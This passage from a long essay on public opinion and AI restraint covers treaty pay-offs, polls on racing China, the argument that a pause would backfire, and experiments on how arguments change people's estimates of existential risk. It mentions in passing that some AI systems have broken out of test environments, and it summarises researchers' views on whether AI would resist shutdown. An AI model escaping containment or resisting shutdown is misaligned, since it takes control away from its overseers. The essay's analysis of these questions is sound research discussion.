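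In this example, a higher risk estimate never makes A willing to stop alone, because stopping alone removes none of the risk (r is zero in the threshold formula). But it can make A willing to stop together with B. Someone who became convinced of the risk might therefore start to support a treaty while still opposing a national ban, and a pollster who asked only about the ban would see no change.

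A verified agreement also changes the pay-offs. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and both countries have agreed to hold back. If A cheats and B does not notice, A gets 104. If B notices in time, B starts racing again and A gets 88. If the probability that B notices in time is d, A can expect 104 − 16d from cheating. This is less than the 100 A gets from keeping the agreement if d is above 25 percent, so inspections can deter cheating without being perfect. At a risk of 30 percent, A has no reason to cheat even in secret, and inspections are useful mainly to reassure B.

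This works only if inspectors catch a cheating country before it gains an unbeatable lead. It also depends on what governments want. A leader obsessed with beating the rival might value racing alone at 200, and would then be tempted to cheat secretly unless the risk was above 50 percent.

Vox cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as evidence that countries can agree on limits in advance. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to station nuclear weapons in space. But they gave up fairly little, since each could already destroy the other with missiles launched from the ground. Whoever builds superintelligence could gain much more, so a treaty against it would require a larger sacrifice.

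### The argument that a pause would backfire

Some opponents of restraint think it would increase the danger. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, argued this in her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She assumed that a realistic pause would leave out some countries and would not stop companies from making better computer chips.

She expected such a pause to push research abroad or underground, with the least cautious researchers joining laboratories in countries without a pause while the careful ones obeyed the law. One reply is that training the most advanced systems also takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and specialised chips that few companies can make. If governments control the chips, a breakaway laboratory will struggle to keep up. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing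 power, so a secret project that is impossible when a ban begins may be easy ten years later.

Belrose also feared a sudden jump when the pause ended. Chips would have improved, so developers could immediately train far larger systems and skip the intermediate ones, whose failures would have shown people what to fix. The seriousness of this problem depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers can buy about 19 percent more after a six-month pause, but 32 times as much after ten years. Governments could limit chips as well, or lift the pause gradually by raising the permitted size of new systems in small steps. But limits on chips would make the pause more expensive and harder to negotiate, and a gradual return would work only if governments could still enforce the rules.

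Her remaining objection was that safety research depends on experiments with capable systems. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models about as strong as GPT-4, and she thought that theorists who worked before such models existed had made little progress. This objection is weaker now, because a pause that began in 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study, including some that have broken out of their test environments. But if superintelligence would behave quite differently from these systems, a long pause would still keep researchers from testing the behavior that matters most.

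Belrose was also optimistic about alignment, partly because developers can inspect and adjust an AI model's internals in ways that aren't possible with a human brain. Evidence that alignment is harder than she thought might raise her risk estimate, but it would not necessarily persuade her to support a pause, because researchers would then need good experiments even more, and she expects a pause to prevent them.

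### Competition with China in opinion polls

The public seems to accept part of the race argument. Respondents to a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov survey would rather slow AI than stop it, which CBS News attributes partly to a perceived need to compete with China. That is plausible, although people can hold both opinions without basing one on the other. Respondents were even more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. More wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, and their views did not closely follow age or party.

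In the AP-NORC poll of the same month, about 80 percent of adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competition with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah, told the newspaper that she doesn't see why Americans should develop AI in a less humane way just because China is developing it too.

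Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that a similar share, 43 percent, thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate it that highly (54 against 34 percent), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56 against 26 percent). The importance older people place on American leadership may help explain why fewer of them told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

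People who doubt that America leads in AI are probably also less persuaded by the argument that a pause would give up its lead. Only 12 percent of respondents told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent said China was ahead, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Someone who believes that China is ahead could conclude that America must hurry, or that only an agreement with China would make anyone safer.

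Earlier polls presented the choice between caution and speed more directly. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 Americans in September 2023. Vox reports that five of the survey's questions presented the argument that America should have superintelligence before China does, and that a majority rejected it each time. One question mentioned a drawback of restraint, that American companies might fall behind China. Even so, 67 percent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, and 14 percent disagreed.

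The institute's questions from June 2024 are less informative. TIME reports that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who cared only about beating China might well choose it. In another question, 50 percent wanted America to use its advantage to keep every country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23 percent wanted America to build one quickly and gain a decisive advantage over China. Neither option required America to give up its lead. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters don't see stopping AI as an option, but also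 don't want to let companies do whatever they like.

A pollster can also word the question to favour the other side. America's New Majority Project, which warns that limits on American AI may let China take the lead, found that a plurality agreed the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The project concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, but it also found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

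The institute's aims cannot fully explain its results, because other pollsters have found similar majorities. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm. About 80 percent favoured careful development, and about 20 percent preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found that 9 percent of adults wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if it meant fewer rules for safety and data security. Another 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent who preferred to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly.

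"Careful" can mean anything from a product test to a ban, so these majorities do not show how many people would accept a pause while China continued. A pollster could find out by asking a random half of respondents about a pause in America alone, and the other half about a pause that China also joins, with inspections. The difference in support would show how much the race argument matters to the public.

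### Which rules people prefer in seven countries

Most of this evidence is American, but a pause would also need support elsewhere. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals in a conjoint experiment, where the researchers varied the proposals' features to see which ones affected people's choices. Each proposal aimed either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare after reading about its benefits and risks in each.

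A proposal's aim affected respondents' choices most. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Even the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale, so most people seem to prefer any form of regulation to none.

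The results by country are less encouraging for a treaty to stop the race, which would need the United States and China more than any other countries. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. China was also the only country where the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

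Respondents who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did those who found its effects unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not people's perception of risk, so this result does not show that making someone more afraid would change their choice. They also asked about the risks of AI at work, in policing and in war, rather than existential risk. Respondents who believed that countries should cooperate on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international rules. If people who fear AI don't share that belief, they may want strict national rules but have little interest in a treaty, which would answer the argument that restraint lets rival countries get ahead.

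### Supporting a pause without expecting one

People sometimes support a form of restraint that they do not expect to happen. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. None of the 21 was strongly confident that the pause was realistic, and most contributors did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned of.

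Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". He and many others hoped for something short of a pause. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to draw attention to AI's risks because he thought regulators, not signatures, could make a difference. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers signed even though he applied the race argument to companies. He said they were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust one another to do the same.

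These signatories mostly doubted that a pause would happen, not that it would help. Some did think a six-month pause was the wrong step, but others, such as the software developer Simon Mendelsohn, thought slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. Signing takes little effort, so even a small chance of influencing companies or regulators can justify it. A law that closes laboratories would require much greater sacrifices, and people may demand more evidence that it will work before they support it.

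The interviews also leave out people who, like Geoffrey Hinton at the time, shared the worry but did not sign the open letter and thought a pause was hopeless. Struckman and Kupiec therefore show that some people support a pause without expecting it to happen, but not how common this view is among people who accept the risk.

### Trust in governments and companies

Someone has to enforce any restraint, and few Americans trust their politicians to handle AI well. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 31 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent said neither could be trusted. About 80 percent of the same sample gave high priority to the government keeping AI under human control, so at least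 19 percent must have wanted this while trusting neither party to handle AI well.

Some people who disapprove of the government want more restraint. Stewart complains in the Los Angeles Times story that the government lets companies do whatever they want. People may also distrust the companies even more than the government. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Someone who trusts neither may still prefer an imperfect regulator to a company that supervises itself.

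It is unclear whether trust in government increases support for restraint. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of slowing AI and of bans, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. They asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and people can agree with that while imagining quite modest rules. Trust may matter more for a ban, which would give the authorities more power. The surveys also covered different countries and years, which could explain the difference.

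People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies fourth. Fox's four options did not include scientists, which may be why the industry came first in its poll. A proposal to give these decisions to a scientific body might therefore attract some of the people who would oppose giving them to a president.

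Some people have low expectations of government but still don't oppose its involvement. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT who signed the pause letter, was encouraged that the Biden administration had begun to take AI seriously. He told Struckman and Kupiec that officials would "probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it".

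## How much arguments change people's risk estimates

People who put the existential risk close to zero have little reason to support a pause, even if they expect rivals to join it and inspectors to enforce it. The most direct way to change their minds is to show them the argument for the risk. Researchers have presented that argument in single paragraphs, headlines, long essays, a public talk and interviews of up to an hour, and people's estimates usually went up a little. But none of these studies set out to recruit sceptics, so they give only indirect evidence of how an argument affects someone who firmly disbelieves in the risk.

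### Single arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, polled about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in its main round. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

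In the main round, 65 percent gave the same estimate both times, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If those percentages are exact, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time, so it is not certain that the arguments raised estimates.

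One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising risk estimates. People's opinion of an argument is therefore a poor guide to how it changes their beliefs. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

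The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar processes becoming dangerous, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools or events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments closer to the four premises, in which AI is a rival species or a capable agent with bad goals, came next. Only about 45 people read each argument, so this ranking could easily change in a larger study.

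An appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments. Participants read that experts gave extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". A commenter on the post suggests that people moved towards the number they had just read. That would explain the result, since the median estimate was 11 percent and the average was 24 percent, so most participants would have moved down. The same sentence might have raised the estimate of a sceptic who started at 0.1 percent.

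Counterarguments had a larger effect than the arguments. When AI Impacts listed some under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When it removed them, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments probably caused the difference, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of assigning people at random, and only 40 people saw the longer version. The group calls its poll "small and scrappy" and did not check carefully for errors. Still, people who hear about AI risk outside a survey will eventually hear counterarguments too, so an argument may shift estimates by less than 1.3 points in a real debate.

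### How the answer format affects the result

AI Impacts collected estimates in three ways, and the method greatly affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose between buttons showing ranges gave lower estimates from the start. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Some apparent changes of opinion are therefore due to imprecise use of the slider, and how worried the public appears depends partly on which answers a poll offers.

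Averages in percentage points have another drawback, which matters most for sceptics. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, so equally strong evidence adds very different numbers of points depending on where the person starts:

| Estimate before | After evidence that doubles the odds | After evidence that raises the odds tenfold |
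|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

An argument strong enough to raise an undecided person's estimate from 50 to 91 percent would raise that of the sceptic in the top row by less than one percentage point. A change that small would be too small to notice in an average over a few hundred people.

Broad answer ranges can hide large changes in people's risk estimates. If the lowest option is "under 5 percent", a sceptic whose estimate rises from 0.1 to 4 percent gives the same answer twice. Yet someone who thinks a pause would halve the risk and do a hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe should start to support it at 2 percent. A study could therefore miss a change that would matter for the sceptic's attitude to restraint. To detect it, researchers would have to let people enter small numbers, then report how many times higher the new estimate is than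 the old one.

### Headlines and news stories

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

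The existential-risk headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The effect was about 6 percent of the length of the five-point scale and about 3 percent of the length of the ten-point scale.

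Even the clearer result measures risk estimates only loosely, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader who concluded that AI could overpower humanity, but that engineers would prevent it, might well have given a higher rating. Hoes and Gilardi recognised after the first experiment that their capability measure might combine different things, and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

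The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as bias and misinformation. There was no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so headlines about extinction may add to people's worries without becoming their main worry.

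Whole news items seem to raise people's risk estimates more than headlines do. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos from outlets such as CNN, The Economist and Fox News. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The largest rise followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject.

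These increases are several times as large as those in the AI Impacts poll, but the study had no control group. People who answer a question, watch a video about the end of humanity and then see the question again can guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The estimates may also have been easier to change in 2023, since only about 12 percent of participants named AI when asked, before they saw the item, for three events that could cause human extinction within a century.

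The Observatory found that items from outlets people trusted tended to raise awareness more, and concluded that reputable media are more effective. That may be right, but only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in length, argument and speaker. Showing the same article under the names of two different outlets would be a better test.

### Long essays and their effect a month later

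Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* comes closest to a randomised trial of long reading about existential risk from AI. Years before ChatGPT, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked roughly 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether people live in a computer simulation. Seventy percent of participants said they had finished their essay.

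Overall, concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four essays on AI did not differ significantly in their effect, but taken together they left readers more concerned than the placebo did. Ratings for individual steps of the argument also rose slightly. The rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile went from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for its chance of defeating humanity went from 6.8 to 7.1. The rating for human-level AI arriving before 2100 was lower and rose only from 5.7 to 5.9.

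A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Few other studies of AI risk checked whether their effects lasted, so this is useful evidence that people don't simply forget the argument or return to their old view. However, about a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

The readers were also unusual. Nearly all of them had heard of the debate, 60 percent knew it fairly well, and they liked the blog enough to take part as a favour to its author, Alexander, who wrote one of the four essays. A commenter suspected that people had agreed with him out of politeness, and wondered whether the result would hold for someone "less beloved". The placebo only partly addresses this concern, because most readers could presumably tell whether their essay was meant to alarm them.

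The comments also suggest what puts readers off. One reader objected that an essay relied too much on the worries of important people, because an outsider couldn't tell whether the author had picked them selectively. The same reader stopped at a passage that assumed readers would expect a superintelligent machine to see that making paperclips is silly. They had never thought so, and felt patronised. Essay writers have to guess what readers will object to, and they lose some readers when they guess wrong.

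### Newcomers and people who know the argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a live event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes, which let people raise their own objections.

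The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. A third of the audience raised their answer, 7 percent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The median went from 50 to 70 percent, which sounds more dramatic, but people chose between seven ranges and the middle person had moved up by one. How far people moved depended on how familiar they said they had been with the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
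|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since people who have heard an argument before have already reacted to it and learn little from hearing it again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been more receptive to the counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates and the rest did not move, so the drop in their average may well be chance.

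The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds could have concluded that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Other studies only weakly support the idea that newcomers are more persuadable. On Slate Star Codex, readers with little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for everyone, and Alexander could not rule out noise. Field found only small shifts when experts read short texts, but most of those experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

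The Harvard figures are a poor guide to how a talk would affect the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and their median risk estimate was already 50 percent before it began. Only about half of the 180 or so people present completed both surveys. There was no control group, and one of the two people who reported the results had given the talk. Although the poll was anonymous, people may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

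The survey's instruction to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside interference is worth copying, because it kept people's expectations of restraint out of their risk estimates. But the survey did not measure whether people wanted restraint, only whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Since 93 percent had agreed beforehand, agreement had little room to rise.

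### Objections from AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for existential risk from AI and asking what they thought. The two central claims were that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, both of which would be dangerous (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). The researchers were fairly evenly split on each claim.

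Many who rejected the first claim expected engineers to solve the problem as a normal part of building AI, or to catch it in tests before release. Others said that humanity survives even though people's goals conflict, or that an AI's goals needn't match human ones perfectly. Those who rejected the second claim mostly thought that designers would not give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown, or that somebody would be watching it. Seventeen of the 97 were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

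Most of these objections concern what developers will do, so further reasoning about what a superintelligence would want does not answer them. A researcher who trusts pre-release testing needs to hear about tests that failed. Another group, about a fifth of the researchers, thought people would never build AI that could replace human workers in general. Some of them were less firm than they sounded. Nine of the 30 researchers who said at some point that it wouldn't happen also gave a date for it during the same interview.

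Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of those, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work. News about AI can't explain much of this, because ChatGPT had not yet come out.

Neither a researcher's forecast of when advanced AI would arrive nor their sympathy with the arguments during the interview was closely related to whether the interview had a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether they said at the time that they had changed their mind about something, which correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. Of the 58 people asked, 41% said they had, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unmoved.

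The follow-up question was whether the interview had a lasting effect, so a researcher could truthfully say yes after becoming more confident that people who worry about AI are wrong, or after just learning that the field exists. It is also awkward to tell an interviewer that an hour of conversation made no difference, so people may report an effect more readily than they revise an estimate. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article, while 20 percent of the AI Impacts participants raised their risk estimate. The texts and samples differed, but asking people how they have changed probably makes it easy to get a large result.

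### Why facts may work better on conspiracy theories than on forecasts

Conversations let people hear answers to their own objections, and experiments show that they can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model then argued against it. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. In a control group that chatted with the AI about something else, belief fell by 1.4 points.

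To find out what caused the change, Costello and colleagues removed one possible cause at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies or telling it to inform instead of persuade. A single message tailored to the person's reasons produced about 79 percent of the effect. But when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Persuaded participants mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. In the team's earlier experiments, published in 2024, the effect lasted at least two months.

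The right facts might also persuade some people who doubt the risk from AI, because some of their doubts are about matters of fact. A person who believes that AI systems never do anything their makers didn't ask for can learn about cases in which they did. The interviews with AI researchers suggest that such beliefs are common even among experts, and talking with a sceptic could reveal which of them they hold.

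Forecasts are harder to settle, because nobody can look up whether superintelligence will destroy humanity. People who doubted the moon landing could learn from Costello and colleagues' AI that the flag had a rod along its top edge. Nearly half of the AI's distinct claims in the first experiment were specific and factual, and only about 4 percent were inferences. The case for existential risk starts from some facts about present systems but relies more on inferences about systems that don't exist, so a sceptic can accept all the facts and reject the inferences.

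Researchers have tried the method on events that were still unfolding, which is a little closer to a forecast. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that began within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Participants discussed conspiracy theories about the shooting with an AI, read static information, or debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. Investigators did not yet know everything about the shooting, but it had already happened and more evidence was coming, whereas the decisive evidence about an existential catastrophe would come too late to be of use.

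Experts also have no agreed estimate for an AI to pass on. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. For the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the results of expert surveys. Someone who consulted several chatbots could therefore get the false impression that experts agree.

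If an AI persuades a sceptic that the risk is real, that isn't evidence that it is. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which the AI argued for false conspiracy theories. If the same technique can make people believe in a conspiracy or stop believing in one, a sceptic who changes their mind after talking to an AI may have heard a better argument or only a more fluent one.

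Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of such conversations about AI risk. The closest human equivalent, an eight-week debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters, changed few minds. A trial could ask sceptics for their main reason for doubt, have an AI or an expert respond to it, compare the effect with that of a conversation on another subject, and ask for their risk estimates again two months later. It should also include people who start with high estimates, because the AI might simply pull everyone towards 10 percent. That would raise the estimate of a sceptic who started at 0.1 percent but lower that of the average participant in the AI Impacts poll, who started at 24 percent.

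## Whether a changed risk belief changes support for restraint, or the reverse

Persuading a sceptic that the risk is real will make him support restraint only if beliefs about risk affect attitudes to restraint. The two certainly go together. In the AIMS survey, perceived risk had a correlation of about 0.6 with support for slowing AI and for bans. But at least three processes could produce that figure:

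1. Belief shapes attitude. People come to fear AI, and so they want limits on it.
2. Attitude shapes belief. People dislike the proposed limits, and so they decide that the danger must be small.
3. Something else shapes both. People who distrust new technology, for example, may fear AI and also want to slow it, without either opinion affecting the other.

Bullock and colleagues treated perceived risk as a predictor of support for restraint when they analyzed the survey. That choice is reasonable, but the same answers would fit a model in which support for restraint predicts perceived risk.

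How to persuade opponents of restraint depends on which process is at work. If beliefs about the risk shape attitudes toward restraint, better evidence of the danger should increase support. If attitudes shape beliefs, opponents may resist that evidence until someone offers a remedy they can accept. If a general distrust of technology shapes both, opponents could become convinced of the risk and oppose restraint as firmly as before.

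Even if beliefs about risk do shape support for restraint, there may be another step in between. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers help predict which others. Support for legal rules depended largely on whether respondents thought existing regulation went far enough. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI but believes the authorities have it under control has little reason to ask for more regulation. However, these data are also correlational.

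### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose researchers give an alarming article about AI to a random half of their participants, and that half ends up both more worried and more supportive of a pause than the other half. The article caused both changes, because chance alone decided who read it. But the increase in worry may not have caused the increase in support. Readers may also have become angry with AI companies, learned that many scientists want a pause, or been persuaded by a direct argument for one.

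Researchers often try to address this with mediation analysis. They compare equally worried people who did and did not read the article, and check whether their support still differs. If it doesn't, worry probably explains the article's effect. But the researchers randomised only who read the article, not how worried they became. The readers who became more worried may be those who already distrusted technology companies, and that distrust may be why they became more supportive of a pause.

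A better experiment would vary the argument about the risk separately from the argument about the remedy. Each participant would read two short texts. One would either argue that AI poses an existential risk, without mentioning any policy, or be about something unrelated. The other would either argue that a pause would cost little, without mentioning any danger, or be about something unrelated. Everyone would then give a risk estimate and their attitude to a pause. The three explanations predict different results:

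| Explanation | The risk argument changes | The argument about cost changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shapes attitude | risk estimates and support for a pause | support for a pause only |
| Attitude shapes belief | risk estimates at most | support for a pause and risk estimates |
| Something else shapes both | risk estimates only | support for a pause only |

Risk beliefs and support for restraint may each affect the other, and a risk argument could also increase support in another way, such as by making people angry. Researchers could check this by testing several risk arguments and a text that makes people angry with AI companies without mentioning danger. If the arguments that raise risk estimates most also raise support most, and the text meant to cause anger barely raises it, the change in belief is probably what increases support. The researchers should also ask participants how much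 of the risk they expect a pause to remove.

Experiments that test whether changing risk beliefs changes support for restraint would need many participants. In the AIMS survey, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with about half a standard deviation more support for slowing AI. If this link is entirely due to perceived risk increasing support, a text that raises perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation should raise support by a tenth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers need about 1,600 people in each of the two groups they compare. If the text raises perceived risk by only a tenth of a standard deviation, they need about 6,300 in each. A small study that finds no change in support is therefore weak evidence that belief has no effect.

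### Tests by people who want to raise concern

Several people and organisations that want the public to worry more about AI have tested how to achieve this. Their tests measured policy support or willingness to act as well as risk estimates, but none had an untreated control group.

Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, describes a pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. The texts covered experts' worries about AI, the tendency of AI systems to take their goals literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old heir has to hire an adult to run a huge company, and a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Afterward, 79 percent of participants said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81 percent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

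These percentages are almost certainly too high. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and nobody rated their concern or support before reading. The answer options also included three degrees of "more" but only one of "less".

The study also shows how hard it is to separate belief from attitude. The story about gradual loss of control had the largest average effect on both concern and support for regulation, although the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. But in that story, one character wants to regulate all AI companies so that they move slowly and safely, and another objects that other countries would catch up. Readers may have come to favour regulation because the story frightened them or because they agreed with the first character.

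Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to learn which messages would best move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on behalf of the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public in AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

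Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of the 18 moved people to act. Respondents also judged how compelling each message was, which was a poor guide to a message's effect in the AI Impacts poll. With only three messages on each theme, one unpopular message can pull down the average. Mental health would have scored about zero, the midpoint of the scale, without a message about an AI therapist.

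Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. A simpler possibility is that many respondents did not believe the messages about extinction. If so, the ranking shows how the messages affect people who have not accepted the risk, but not what those people would do if they accepted it.

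Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms. A law passed to protect children from chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also reduce existential risk. Support for restraint could grow this way without any change in people's beliefs about existential risk. But people would probably support only milder restraints, since a parent worried about chatbots has no obvious reason to want a ban on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that such campaigns could end with age limits and other shallow measures.

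### Support for safety rules among people who do not fear catastrophe

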